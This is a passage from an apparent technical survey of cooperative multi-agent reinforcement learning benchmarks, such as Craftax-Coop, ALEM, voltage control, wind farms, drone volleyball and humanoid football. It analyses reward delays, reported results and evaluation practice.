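Li, Chang and colleagues conclude that OMIGA and InSPO have significant advantages. The results support this for InSPO on medium-quality data, where it did much better on the insertion task. Plain imitation does just as well on good data, so those datasets don't test whether a method can learn more than copying. Results on stacking in turns, the hardest task, vary too much between runs to rank the methods, with standard deviations from 0.27 to 0.42 on expert data.

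The three-page paper does not give the action dimensions, episode limits or online reward, and the code had not yet been released when the paper appeared. Li, Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the environments may not be random enough, so anyone who adopts the suite should start with the open-loop check.

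## Long-horizon environments with discrete actions: Multi-Agent Craftax

Craftax is a survival game on a grid, and a complete run through it takes tens of thousands of steps. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *Craftax*, built it for single-agent research. Al Omari and colleagues turned it into two team benchmarks. Craftax-MA puts several identical agents into the same game, while Craftax-Coop gives three agents different abilities. Both demand far more planning than SMAC or Multi-Agent MuJoCo, but their actions are discrete, and the agents trained so far rarely live long enough to reach the parts that need the planning. (A different environment has almost the same name. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) introduces its own Multi-Agent Craftax, which is for studying how agents learn from one another's behaviour.)

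### The game

The world has nine floors, starting with grassland and descending through dungeons, caves, and realms of fire and ice to a final boss. The game generates a new world for every episode. Each agent sees only its surroundings, its own inventory, and a little information about its teammates.

Agents choose from a list of actions such as moving one tile, sleeping or crafting a particular tool. One action, "Do", mines, drinks or attacks depending on what the agent is facing. Al Omari and colleagues count 53 actions inherited from the original game, but Matthews and colleagues list 43, as does EnvPool's *Craftax*, the documentation for a C++ reimplementation. It is worth checking the number in the code before comparing results.

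Reward comes mainly from achievements, such as collecting iron or defeating a zombie, and each counts only the first time in an episode. The original game has 65 of them, worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points depending on difficulty. Matthews and colleagues first tried one point for each, but monsters quickly killed agents that entered the dungeon, so the agents learned to stay out. Agents also receive a reward of 0.1 for each health point they gain and a penalty of 0.1 for each one they lose.

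In the team versions, each agent can earn each achievement once, and by default all agents share the reward. The maximum is 226 points per agent in Craftax-MA and 581 for the whole team in Craftax-Coop. Three agents with no restrictions could earn 678, so the Craftax-Coop maximum is presumably lower because some roles cannot complete every achievement.

| Role in Craftax-Coop | What only this agent can do |
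| --- | --- |
| Miner | craft pickaxes and torches, place stone |
| Forager | hunt for food, collect water, grow crops |
| Warrior | craft swords of stone or better, craft arrows |

The warrior also does double damage, and the forager can carry extra food and water. Agents trade by broadcasting a request, which stays open for 10 steps. A teammate can fill it from any distance. Agents can trade raw materials, food and water, but not finished tools. If an agent dies, a teammate can walk up and revive it with one health point and its inventory intact. The episode ends when all three are dead.

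A single player can finish the original Craftax, so Craftax-MA doesn't require teamwork. Craftax-Coop adds roles to make teamwork necessary. The miner and the warrior die of thirst unless the forager keeps sending them water.

### What it takes to make one sword

The warrior's diamond sword shows what a long horizon means here. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, extended Craftax-Coop into a harder benchmark called ALEM and published its recipes. Without the special forge that ALEM adds, the chain is:

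1. An agent chops wood, which needs no tool.
2. It places a crafting table (2 wood).
3. The miner makes a wooden pickaxe (1 wood).
4. The miner digs out stone and coal.
5. The miner makes a stone pickaxe (1 wood, 1 stone).
6. The miner finds and mines iron.
7. The team adds a furnace (1 stone), and the miner makes an iron pickaxe (1 each of wood, stone, iron and coal).
8. The miner finds and mines two diamonds.
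9. The warrior requests diamonds, and the miner sends them.
10. The warrior makes the sword (1 wood, 2 diamonds).

The sword takes only 13 units of material, but the steps must be done in the order listed. The box-carrying task has a chain of about four steps. The miner must also stay alive throughout, because no one else can make a pickaxe.

Rewards come fairly quickly along this long chain because every step except the trade has its own achievement. The longer delays come from survival. In ALEM, the miner starts with 9 units of water and loses one every 20 to 30 steps, so a miner who never receives water starts losing health only after 180 to 270 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty that far away has only 7 to 16% of its full weight.

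### What the experiments found

Al Omari and colleagues trained each method for 1 billion steps with three seeds. In Craftax-MA, MAPPO stayed below 15% of the maximum reward of 226 for every team size. Larger teams did worse, and shared reward was only part of the cause. Even when each agent received its own reward, the agents collected less food, water and stone as the team grew, probably because they were competing for the same supplies.

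Multi-Agent Craftax compares MAPPO, IPPO and PQN in Craftax-Coop. PQN is a form of Q-learning, which the paper combines with VDN's sum of agent values. MAPPO learned fastest at first and traded the most. Its warriors also made the most stone swords, which need stone from the miner. IPPO's warriors made fewer, and PQN's made none. Yet MAPPO finished slightly behind the other two.

More trading didn't produce a higher score, perhaps because a stone sword is only one of dozens of achievements and a team at this level earns most of its points from things each agent can do alone. The ALEM experiments also tested language models, with a similar result. GPT-5.4 teams averaged 49 trades per evaluation and Gemini 3.1 Pro teams 29, but the Gemini teams earned far more of the reward for coordinated tasks. Trade counts are therefore a poor measure of cooperation unless the benchmark also records how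 the traded goods were used.

Al Omari and colleagues then watched episodes of fully trained agents and found that most died of thirst or hunger. To test whether the delay was to blame, they used the immediate reward for food and water mentioned earlier, which raised MAPPO's returns. It added 0.1 points for each unit gained and subtracted 0.1 for each unit lost.

They also trained MAPPO for 5 billion steps. The last 4 billion added only about 2% of the maximum reward, or roughly 12 points. At the end, fewer than 2% of episodes reached the third of the nine floors.

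### Why the agents stall

Al Omari and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to the difficulty of assigning credit over time and to poor exploration. The food-and-water experiment is good evidence for the credit assignment problem. Over an episode, the extra rewards add up to a tenth of the difference between an agent's final and starting stocks. Stocks are capped, so this total is small compared with 581 points, and the improvement must have come mostly from agents behaving better.

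The delay may be a problem partly because of how the learner was set up. PPO usually blends short and long estimates of future reward, and a parameter $\lambda$ sets the blend. The tuned PPO methods in the ALEM paper used $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, so a typical update looks about

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma\lambda} = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.8} \approx 5 \text{ steps}$$

ahead. News of a penalty 180 steps away has to pass through nearly 40 successive value estimates to reach the action that caused it. This is the same mechanism that made long chains hard for one-step Q-learning. The search over settings for these methods varied neither parameter, so it's still possible that a longer reach would help a lot. Trying $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 0.999$ would be a cheap first experiment.

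The evidence about exploration is harder to interpret because the original game shows a similar stall with one agent, so the difficulty isn't specific to teams. Matthews and colleagues trained PPO with memory for 10 billion steps, but the agent barely improved on its results at 1 billion and still didn't reach the third floor. Three standard methods that reward agents for seeing something new did not help, and one made results significantly worse.

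Early death, for example from thirst, would keep agents near the surface just as poor exploration would. In the single-agent game, episodes usually last hundreds of steps, although the limit is 100,000. An experiment could separate the two causes by giving the agents unlimited food and water and counting how many floors they reach. If they still stay near the surface, poor exploration is the likelier cause.

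The training settings are another possible cause. Al Omari and colleagues took their PPO settings from the single-agent work, where Matthews and colleagues had tuned them one at a time with a single seed. They included a learning rate that shrinks during training. In the single-agent runs of 1 billion and 10 billion steps, reward climbed faster near the end, at roughly the same learning rate in both runs. Matthews and colleagues took this as a sign that the schedule was shaping the curve. The plateau in Craftax-Coop may be partly due to the same schedule.

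The ranking of the three methods is even less certain. MAPPO ran with fewer parallel copies of the game than IPPO because of memory limits, and with three seeds the paired test described earlier can't give a p-value below 1/8.

### Later results: ALEM

ALEM lets researchers check whether better tuning solves the problem. It adds a message channel and tasks that two or three agents must do at the same moment or hand over within a few steps. Its roles are less rigid, so a warrior can try to make a pickaxe but often fails. A single difficulty setting controls how strict these demands are.

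Tessera and colleagues tuned IPPO, MAPPO and a third PPO method over the same 40 combinations of settings, with five seeds each, and tuned a version of PQN separately. The table gives reward as a percentage of the maximum.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best trained method, 100 million steps | 15.1 | 14.2 | 9.4 |
| Best trained method, 1 billion steps | 21.4 | 19.9 | 15.3 |
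| Hand-written team that sees the full state | 31.1 | 28.3 | 11.4 |
| Three people, one session | 26.6 | – | 22.1 |

No method came close to solving the game even after tuning, so borrowed settings probably don't fully explain the low scores in Craftax-Coop. The percentages from the two benchmarks aren't comparable, though, because ALEM counts an achievement once for the team and Craftax-Coop counts it once for each agent. Tessera and colleagues also tuned on a version with only the first floor, which favours settings that suit the early game.

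Longer training helped more in ALEM than in Craftax-Coop. The strongest method on Hard, a variant of IPPO that generates separate policy weights for each agent, reached 18% after 3 billion steps and was still improving. Its late gains came from coordinated tasks, while its reward from the ordinary game had levelled off.

The three human players, who were researchers on the project, reached 22.1% on Hard after 455 of 10,000 possible steps, without a death. The best trained teams scored 15.3% after 1 billion steps of training and 18% after 3 billion. The trained methods therefore differ only within a range of scores that a competent team can pass in a few hundred steps. ALEM currently compares methods on the opening of a long game, and Craftax-Coop probably does too.

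The language model results offer some support for the exploration explanation. Given the rules as text and no training on the game, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 15.4% on Hard, about the same as the best trained method after a billion steps. On construction tasks, where agents have to gather materials, make tools and then meet to build something, it earned 7% of the available reward, while the trained agents earned none. The model didn't have to discover the recipes by chance because they were in the rules it was given. But 7% is still very little, so knowing the recipes is evidently not enough.

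A benchmark designer can test the later game directly by starting some episodes from saved states, for example on the third floor with iron tools and full supplies. Papers should also report how many steps each team survived and which floors it reached, because a team that explored widely and died early could get the same 15% score as one that lived for thousands of steps without leaving the surface.

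### Long episodes and long sequences of tasks

Some benchmarks are long in a different sense, because agents learn many tasks one after another. *MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2026) trains teams on up to 100 tasks in a row, mostly procedurally generated Overcooked kitchens. The agents can't return to earlier kitchens, and the benchmark tests whether they still remember how to work in them.

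The main score is the number of soups delivered, averaged over all kitchens at the end of training. A score of 1 is what one perfect cook could deliver alone. IPPO with no protection against forgetting scored 0.05 on the easiest kitchens. Online EWC, which discourages changes to network weights that mattered for earlier tasks, scored 1.61 there and 1.13 on the hardest kitchens, with almost no forgetting. But it learned new kitchens more slowly than agents that started from scratch.

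MEAL's tasks do not require planning far ahead within an episode, because cooking and delivering a soup is a short job and each agent sees the whole kitchen. A method with a discount horizon of 100 steps could do very well on MEAL and still fail to keep its miner from dying of thirst in Craftax-Coop. A method that masters Craftax-Coop might forget it after training on something else. Descriptions of MEAL as "long-horizon" should make clear that the term refers to the sequence of tasks.

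*COMRAD* (Nguyen, Zhekov and Tomilin) presents cooperative tasks in the video game Doom, where agents see a three-dimensional world from a first-person view. A generator varies the map within each scenario. Seven baseline methods run at about 25,000 frames per second, and the tasks were hard for methods with centralised training. COMRAD suits tests of coordination from first-person images. Craftax-Coop also has an image mode, but it shows the world from above, and most experiments use a list of symbols instead.

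### What discrete actions leave untested

In Craftax-Coop, an agent next to a tree needs one action to chop it. Sending a diamond to a teammate takes one action from each agent, even if they are on opposite sides of the map. Two robots handing over a diamond would have to approach each other, line up their grippers and transfer the weight, which might take several seconds and hundreds of torque decisions, and a mistake in any of those decisions could make them drop it.

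The game therefore tests whether a team can choose the right sequence of jobs, but not the physical control needed to carry them out. Players can't press too hard on a box or make a small steering error that grows over a long walk. Exploration is also different, because an agent that picks randomly from about 50 actions will sometimes chop a tree by accident, while a robot arm applying random torques to its seven joints will almost never pick up a box.

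PQN with VDN also needs a list of actions to compare, so a good result on Craftax-Coop is little evidence that the method would work on a long manipulation task.

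## Environments that have both long horizons and continuous actions

A few environments combine long episodes with continuous control. They include versions of MABrax that reward a robot only at its goal, simulations of power grids and wind farms, and two simulated team sports, drone volleyball and humanoid football. Their episodes run from 150 to 1,500 decisions, but in most of them an action's main consequences arrive within about 100 steps. (The table leaves out GCMRBench, whose paper doesn't publish these figures.)

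| Environment | Agents | Action values per agent | Decisions per episode | When reward arrives | Estimated reward delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse-goal Ant | 4 | 2 | 1,000 | only at the goal | about 100 steps |
| MAPDN (voltage control) | 6 to 38 | 1 | 240 | every step | 1 step |
| WFCRL (wind farms) | up to 91 | 1 | 150 | every step | a few steps, or 20 to 40 with moving wakes |
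| VolleyBots passing drill | 2 | 4 | up to 800 | at each hit | about 60 steps |
| VolleyBots 3 v 3 | 3 per team | 4 | up to 500 | win or loss | up to a whole rally |
| Humanoid football | 2 per team | 56 | 1,500 | at each goal | often hundreds of steps |

The delays are estimates, and the calculations behind them follow.

### A robot that knows only its destination

*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) removes the speed reward from the tasks for three MABrax robots. On Ant, four agents control one leg each and receive a goal position drawn uniformly from a disc with a 10-metre radius. An episode's score is the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spends within half a metre of the goal. The agents get no reward for merely moving closer to it.

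Only 0.25% of the disc lies within half a metre of its centre, so a robot that starts at the centre and never moves would average 2.5 steps at the goal.

The method, Independent Contrastive RL (ICRL), doesn't need to reach the goal to start learning. It trains two networks, $\phi$ for an agent's observation and action and $\psi$ for a goal, and scores how well they match by the distance between their outputs:

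$$f(o, a, g) = -\lVert \phi(o, a) - \psi(g) \rVert.$$

1. The learner picks a recorded step $(o_i, a_i)$ and looks up a position $g_i$ that the robot reached later in the same episode, on average about 100 steps later.
2. It mixes $g_i$ with positions that followed other recorded steps. The networks learn to pick out the right one, to which they assign the probability

$$\frac{e^{f(o_i, a_i, g_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(o_i, a_i, g_j)}}.$$

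3. After enough training, $e^{f}$ approximates, up to scale, the discounted chance of being at $g$ in the future after taking action $a$.
4. Each agent's policy then learns to choose the actions with the highest $f$.

An ant robot that misses its goal but moves two metres north still provides an example of how to move two metres north. Each agent learns from its own observations and actions, but the goal is defined for the whole robot.

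| Robot | ICRL | IPPO | One controller for the whole robot, trained the same way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 271 | 7 | 235 |
| Half-Cheetah | 902 | 0 | 903 |
| Humanoid | 3 | 0 | 0.2 |

These results are averages over five seeds, taken at the best point of each learning curve, which slightly overstates every method's performance. IPPO made essentially no progress, and its 7 steps on Ant are close to what a motionless robot would collect. This is expected of a method that learns only from reward and almost never receives any. However, IPPO ran with settings from JaxMARL, whose MABrax tasks have dense rewards, so poor tuning may explain part of the failure.

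Humanoid's score of 3 steps is also about what a robot would get by standing still, if its goals come from the same disc. The paper's claim that ICRL consistently reaches the goal therefore holds for Half-Cheetah, partly for Ant and not for Humanoid. Ant's score of 271 is ambiguous because a robot that reaches a quarter of its goals quickly could score the same as one that reaches all of them late. Papers that use the task should report the share of episodes in which the robot reaches the goal and how long it takes.

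Half-Cheetah can't move sideways, so its goals can't come from the same disc as Ant's. It was at its goal for 902 of 1,000 steps, so it needed fewer than 100 steps on average to get there. A standard discount of 0.99 can handle a delay of that length. The task is difficult because random torques almost never make the robot walk to the right place, so it tests exploration more than foresight. A designer can lengthen the delay by enlarging the disc that goals are drawn from.

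A second experiment by Nimonkar and colleagues helps explain why ICRL works. They ran variants on the SMAX map 2s3z with a reward only for winning. After 8 million steps, ICRL won 82% of battles, and a version with one network instead of two won 31%. A simpler method that also relabels failures as successes won none, so relabelling alone was evidently not enough, at least on that map.

The single controller matched the team on Half-Cheetah, and the gap on Ant is within the spread between seeds. Nimonkar and colleagues present this as a favorable result, because splitting a robot among agents sometimes made learning faster. It also means that acting separately added no measurable difficulty, which matters for anyone using these tasks to test teamwork.

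A newer paper, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, uses a similar learned distance as an exploration bonus. Each agent receives the bonus for reaching states that are many steps away from any it has visited in the episode, and the method withholds the bonus when the team's return suffers. The paper tests the method on SMAX, VMAS and MPE, where episodes are short, so sparse-goal Ant would be a natural next test.

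### Voltage control: 240 separate problems

Rooftop solar panels can push the voltage in a local power network too high at midday, and heavy demand can pull it too low at night. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced MAPDN, an environment in which each agent is the inverter of one solar installation. Its single action sets how much reactive power the inverter injects or absorbs, which changes the voltage nearby. The environment has three networks, with 6, 22 and 38 agents. Agents act every 3 minutes, and an episode lasts 240 decisions, or half a day.

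At every step, the reward penalises deviations from the nominal voltage and the use of reactive power. The main score is the controllable rate, the share of steps at which every point in the network stays within 5% of the nominal voltage. *Stabilizing Voltage in Power Distribution Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Transformer* (2022) calls this the most critical metric, since a low rate means the grid is in danger. The metric is strict, because even if each of the 22 regions in the largest network were safe 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole network would be safe only 80% of the time.

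As far as I can tell from the published model, each episode is a series of 240 nearly independent problems, and the best joint action at any moment is the one with the highest immediate reward. Demand and sunshine change from step to step, but the agents don't influence either. Each inverter also sets its reactive power afresh at every step, so its setting at 12:00 doesn't limit its setting at 12:03. History can still help an agent guess what is happening in regions it can't see, but that requires memory, not planning.

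This is easy to test by retraining with a discount factor of 0, which makes the learner ignore all rewards after the next one. If the controllable rate doesn't fall, the environment has no long horizon. A designer could create one by limiting how much an inverter can change its output in a single step, so that agents have to prepare for the midday peak.

Wang and colleagues compared seven algorithms with five seeds each. MADDPG and the closely related MATD3 generally did well, while IPPO and MAPPO did poorly. They suggest that PPO's cautious updates can't keep up with such fast changes. Another possible cause is that PPO evaluates each action partly by later rewards, which only add noise here because the action can't affect them. The discount test would also help to settle this.

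A penalty proportional to the voltage error kept the two smaller networks safe most often, while one that grows with the square of the error worked best on the largest network. Scores are therefore comparable only under the same penalty. *Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control* (2024) instead treats the safe range as a constraint and keeps the original form of reward for its unconstrained baselines.

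The best evidence on cooperation comes from comparisons with two conventional controllers. Droop control has each inverter react only to its own voltage, while optimal power flow solves for the whole network at once using a complete model. In plots for one hard-to-control point in the smallest network, all the methods kept the voltage safe, and MADDPG lost less power than droop control but more than optimal power flow. Coordination therefore saves some power, but much of what MADDPG learned resembled droop control, which uses no coordination. On a winter day in the largest network, MADDPG pushed the voltage the wrong way.

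### Wind farms: a delay that depends on the simulator

A wind turbine leaves a wake of slower, more turbulent air. If a front turbine turns slightly away from the wind, it loses some power but steers its wake away from the turbines behind it. *WFCRL* (Bizon Monroc, Bušić and colleagues, 2025) makes this a cooperative benchmark with layouts of up to 91 turbines, including five real farms. In the main experiments, each agent changes its turbine's angle by up to 5 degrees per step and can spend at most 10% of the time turning. At every step, the agents share a reward equal to the farm's power minus a penalty for wear.

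The need for cooperation is clearer here than in any other environment in this section. The default greedy policy points every turbine straight into the wind, which is best for each turbine on its own. In a row of three turbines, a known coordinated policy produces 21% more power than the greedy one.

WFCRL includes two simulators, and the horizon depends on which one an experiment uses. FLORIS is static, so changing a turbine's angle affects the whole farm at once. Turning to 30 degrees, roughly the angle the learned policies chose for the front turbines, takes at least six moves. In constant wind, the agents then only need to hold still for the rest of the 150 steps. The turbines start at the same angle every time, so an open-loop policy should be able to solve this version.

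FAST.Farm is a dynamic simulator, so wakes take time to travel between turbines. Each step lasts 3 seconds, or 28,800 steps per simulated day. The turbines in the three-turbine row stand 504 metres apart, so in a wind of 8 metres per second, a change at the front turbine reaches the second after about 21 steps and the third after 42. The front turbine loses power immediately, so the learner sees the loss before the benefit. In a farm 5 kilometres long, the delay at the same wind speed would be over 200 steps, longer than the 150-step evaluation episode.

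| Training and test conditions, in FLORIS | IPPO | MAPPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 turbines, constant wind | 239.5 | 237.7 |
| 7 turbines, constant wind | 351.0 | 351.7 |
| 3 turbines, new wind each episode | 406.0 | 372.4 |
| 7 turbines, new wind each episode | 354.6 | 314.6 |

The two methods perform almost the same in constant wind but differ more when the wind changes between episodes. Three value-based methods, whose only actions were to turn 5 degrees either way or stay put, scored between 194 and 211 on the first task. Those scores may reflect the coarse actions or the different learning algorithms.

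Bizon Monroc and colleagues trained on FLORIS because FAST.Farm is slow, so they have no scores for teams that learned from scratch with the delay. When they moved IPPO policies from FLORIS to FAST.Farm, the row of three turbines produced 15% more power than with the greedy policy. Another simulated day of training in FAST.Farm erased that gain. That day allowed only 14 updates if the batches were still 2,048 steps, so the result is weak evidence that the delayed version is unlearnable. It does show that the version with a real delay is currently too slow for routine use.

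### Batteries: a real dependence, often a short one

CityLearn simulates energy use in groups of buildings. Its agents decide, usually once an hour, when to charge and discharge storage such as batteries and hot-water tanks. A simulated year contains 8,760 hourly decisions. Early decisions affect later ones because energy stored at noon is available at night.

Storing energy affects costs hours later, but with hourly decisions that delay spans only a few steps. Suppose a building can sell a unit of solar energy at noon for 10 cents, or store it and avoid paying 30 cents at 8 p.m. Storing it is better. With hourly decisions, 8 p.m. is 8 steps away, and at a discount factor of 0.99 the saving is still worth 28 cents at noon. With a decision every 3 minutes, as in MAPDN, 8 p.m. is 160 steps away and the saving is worth 6 cents, less than the 10 cents from selling, so the learner sells.

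A battery that fills and empties daily also makes each day nearly independent of the next, so the year becomes a series of 365 short problems, much as a running robot's episode is a series of strides. Storage that carries summer heat into winter would create dependence across thousands of hourly steps.

Whether the buildings have to cooperate depends on the reward. If the reward only adds up the buildings' separate bills, each building can minimise its own, but if it also penalises their combined peak demand, they have to avoid charging at the same time. CityLearn's datasets differ in their buildings and devices, so a score is hard to interpret unless the paper also states the dataset, the action dimensions and the episode length.

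### Drone volleyball

Sport combines quick movements with tactics that take several seconds or tens of seconds. *VolleyBots* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of volleyball tasks for simulated drones that carry small rackets. Each drone sets the thrust of its four rotors about 50 times a second.

The two-drone drills are fully cooperative. In Bump and Pass, two drones hit the ball back and forth. In Set and Spike, one drone passes the ball and the other hits it down into a target area, or past a moving defence board in the hard version. A drone that hits out of turn receives a penalty, so the two must cooperate. Episodes last up to 800 steps.

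Xu and colleagues trained five methods for 1 billion steps with five seeds. One version of the reward is positive for hits and other successes and negative for mistakes, and the other adds shaping, such as a small reward for being near the ball.

| Method | Bumps, no shaping | Bumps, shaped | Easy spike, no shaping | Easy spike, shaped | Hard spike, shaped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAPPO | 11.3 | 13.7 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
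| HAPPO | 8.0 | 12.1 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| MAT | 7.4 | 13.1 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| MADDPG | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| QMIX | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

HAPPO is a form of PPO for agents with different roles, and MAT uses a transformer network to choose the agents' actions.

Each spike score, which the paper calls a success rate, is the average of four checks: the first drone hits the ball, the second hits it, the ball goes downwards, and it lands in the target or beats the defence. A score of 0.25 with no variation between seeds almost certainly means that the first drone hit the ball and the other three checks always failed, so none of the methods learned the task without shaping. MAPPO's 0.75 on the hard version is what a team would score if it passed the first three checks every time and never beat the defence. A benchmark should report the final check separately.

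The drones make 13.7 bumps in 800 steps, or about one every 58 steps, so a bad pass has its effect about 60 steps later, when the partner can't reach the ball. MAPPO's discount of 0.995 is high enough to account for that delay, and the rally repeats like a gait. Set and Spike has a longer chain of dependent steps. Its version without reward shaping is a hard exploration test, but so far it doesn't distinguish between the better methods because they all stop at the same point.

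QMIX's failure is weak evidence about discrete control in general, because the version tested allowed two values per action and QMIX also differs from MAPPO in its learning rule. The check from the earlier section, which changes only the actor's output, would show whether the drones need fine control.

Full matches are much harder. Teams that trained against copies or earlier versions of themselves learned to serve in 3 v 3 but developed no real team tactics, and in 6 v 6 none even learned to serve over the net. Matches also complicate a cooperative benchmark because win rates depend on the opponent, so two papers can compare results only if their teams play the same fixed opponent.

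Two different tasks share the name "3 v 3". Xu and colleagues use a 9 by 4.5 metre court and at most 500 steps. *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a 6 by 12 metre court and matches of up to 15 seconds, or 750 steps at 50 decisions a second.

### Humanoid football

*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021) presents the most demanding combination of horizon and action space in this section. Two teams of two humanoids play for 45 seconds. Each player chooses 56 target joint positions every 30 milliseconds, so it makes 1,500 decisions per match. Both teammates receive a reward when their team scores. The players and ball then reset to random positions, and the match continues.

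The reward delay varies with the play. A pass that leads to a goal five seconds later comes 167 decisions before the reward, so a discount factor of 0.99 reduces the reward to 19% of its full weight. The player also has to run and keep its balance throughout, and a fall can ruin the play. This task resembles the box-carrying problem much more than making a robot run in a straight line does.

Evidence that teammates need each other is less direct than in volleyball, because no rule stops one player from dribbling past everyone and scoring. Liu and colleagues report that play developed from individual efforts into passing and positioning, and that stronger teams also coordinated more. Freezing one teammate, as in the earlier check, and playing against a fixed opponent would test more directly whether teammates need each other.

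### Layered skills

Successful methods in both sports used a hierarchy, in which a slow policy decides what to do and fast policies control the body, rather than learning everything at once.

Xu and colleagues used PPO to train separate policies for volleyball drills such as serving, passing and attacking, and wrote rules by hand to choose between them. The resulting volleyball team won 69.5% of 1,000 games against the strongest self-play team, though that opponent could do little more than serve.

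Zhang and colleagues learned the choice of skills as well, in three stages:

1. They trained seven skills with shaped rewards. Each new skill started from the situation that the previous one left behind, because a drone that has just hit the ball is tilted and moving. Without this, drones could not go from attacking to hovering.
2. They froze the skills and trained a strategy by self-play. The strategy acts only when a racket hits the ball or the ball crosses the net, and it collects all the reward between two such events as one reward.
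3. They trained strategy and skills together, with the strategy's reward for both.

The second stage shortens the horizon. If an event happens about every 58 steps, as in the passing drill, a 750-step match contains about 13 strategic decisions. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward at the end of the match has 0.05% of its full weight at the start if discounting is applied per motor step, and 88% if it is applied per event.

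The resulting team won 82.9% of its games on average against five baselines, and 71% against a rule-based team from VolleyBots. The version from the third stage beat the version from the second 71.5% of the time, so tuning skills during real play clearly helped. But the skills could not learn from the match reward alone because it was too rare. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from a reference policy:

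$$r^{\text{skill}} = r^{\text{strategy}} - c\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where KL measures how much the current skill $\pi$ differs from the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Humanoid football relies on even more preparation. The players first learned to imitate recordings of human movement, which produced a controller that turns a general intention, such as running, into joint actions. They then practised drills before learning to play matches, where training encouraged them to stay close to the behaviour they had learned in the drills.

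Ready-made skills remove most of the difficulty this report covers. Agents learn motor control on short tasks with shaped rewards, then only have to make a short sequence of choices from a list, which is closer to Craftax-Coop than to continuous control. A hierarchical method that learns its own skills within the same training budget still faces the full problem. A paper should therefore count pre-training steps and list any shaped rewards, hand-written rules and human recordings. Without that information, comparing a hierarchical team with MAPPO trained from scratch mostly measures how much help each received.

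The volleyball strategy also doesn't use decentralised execution. One network receives information about all six drones and selects a skill for each of the three on its team, so the results don't show that separate agents could coordinate in the same way.

The division between strategy and skills also will not suit every task. Liu and colleagues warn that a natural division is often hard to find and that a bad one can seriously harm performance. The volleyball skills take no information about the other drones, which works because only one drone touches the ball at a time. When two robots carry a box, both press on it at once, and each has to adjust its grip many times a second to the other's movements. A "lift" skill that has no information about the partner would therefore leave out the hardest part of the job.

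## How to run a fair comparison on long continuous tasks

Comparisons in cooperative MARL usually start from the protocol proposed in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022), which reviewed 75 papers. A third of those papers gave no measure of uncertainty, and QMIX's scores on one SMAC map differed between papers even when the game version and training time matched.

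Later papers have kept some of the protocol's defaults and changed others. One of them, *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025), compares 11 methods.

| | Training runs per method | Episodes per evaluation | Evaluation interval | Summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gorsane and colleagues | 10 | 32 | 10,000 steps | IQM, 95% interval |
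| Tessera and colleagues (2026) | 10 | 32 | 5% of training | IQM, 95% interval |
| Pshenitsyn and colleagues | 3 | 1,000 | 10,000 to 1 million steps | IQM, 95% interval |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | 5 | 100 | 50,000 steps | mean, 75% interval |

The defaults suit short SMAC battles, and several of them need changing for long episodes.

### Fix the task variant

Researchers should choose the tasks before they see any results. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the 2019 SMAC data, in which QMIX was the best of four methods over 14 maps. When they kept only six maps, a common number in published papers, VDN did as well as QMIX and learned faster.

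Method rankings also change between benchmarks. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested their 11 methods on cooperative tasks without opponents, giving every method the same number of steps on each task. The table shows mean returns for five of the methods, where higher is better. QPLEX is a more flexible relative of QMIX, and MAT-DEC is a decentralised version of MAT.

| Task | QMIX | QPLEX | MAA2C | MAPPO | MAT-DEC |
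| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foraging, 3 agents, 8×8 grid | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Foraging, 5 agents, 20×20 grid | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Warehouse, 4 robots, smallest map | 0.0 | 11.7 | 6.9 | 17.1 | 27.9 |
| Spread, 4 agents | −1,278 | −767 | −1,190 | −971 | −1,067 |
| Spread, 8 agents | −6,414 | −13,260 | −5,962 | −5,926 | −6,843 |
| Cooperative Pong | 199.6 | 197.8 | −0.3 | 13.2 | 200.0 |
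| Overcooked, Asymmetric Advantages | 300 | 0 | 488 | 0.3 | 0 |

QPLEX was the best of the 11 methods on Spread with four agents and the worst with eight. Three methods that add exploration bonuses, EOI, EMC and MASER, had done very well on SMAC or a football game but mostly did worse than the standard methods here.

Some of these swings may come from the set-up. Papadopoulos and colleagues did little tuning, and MAPPO's 0.3 on a kitchen where the closely related MAA2C scored 488 looks more like a bad hyperparameter setting than a real difference. With five runs, a 75% interval is also only about half as wide as a 95% one. The study is good evidence that a ranking from one task may not hold on another, or even on a larger version of the same task. Value-based methods such as QMIX ran on every task, so the actions must have been discrete, and the study can't show which method is best at continuous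 control.

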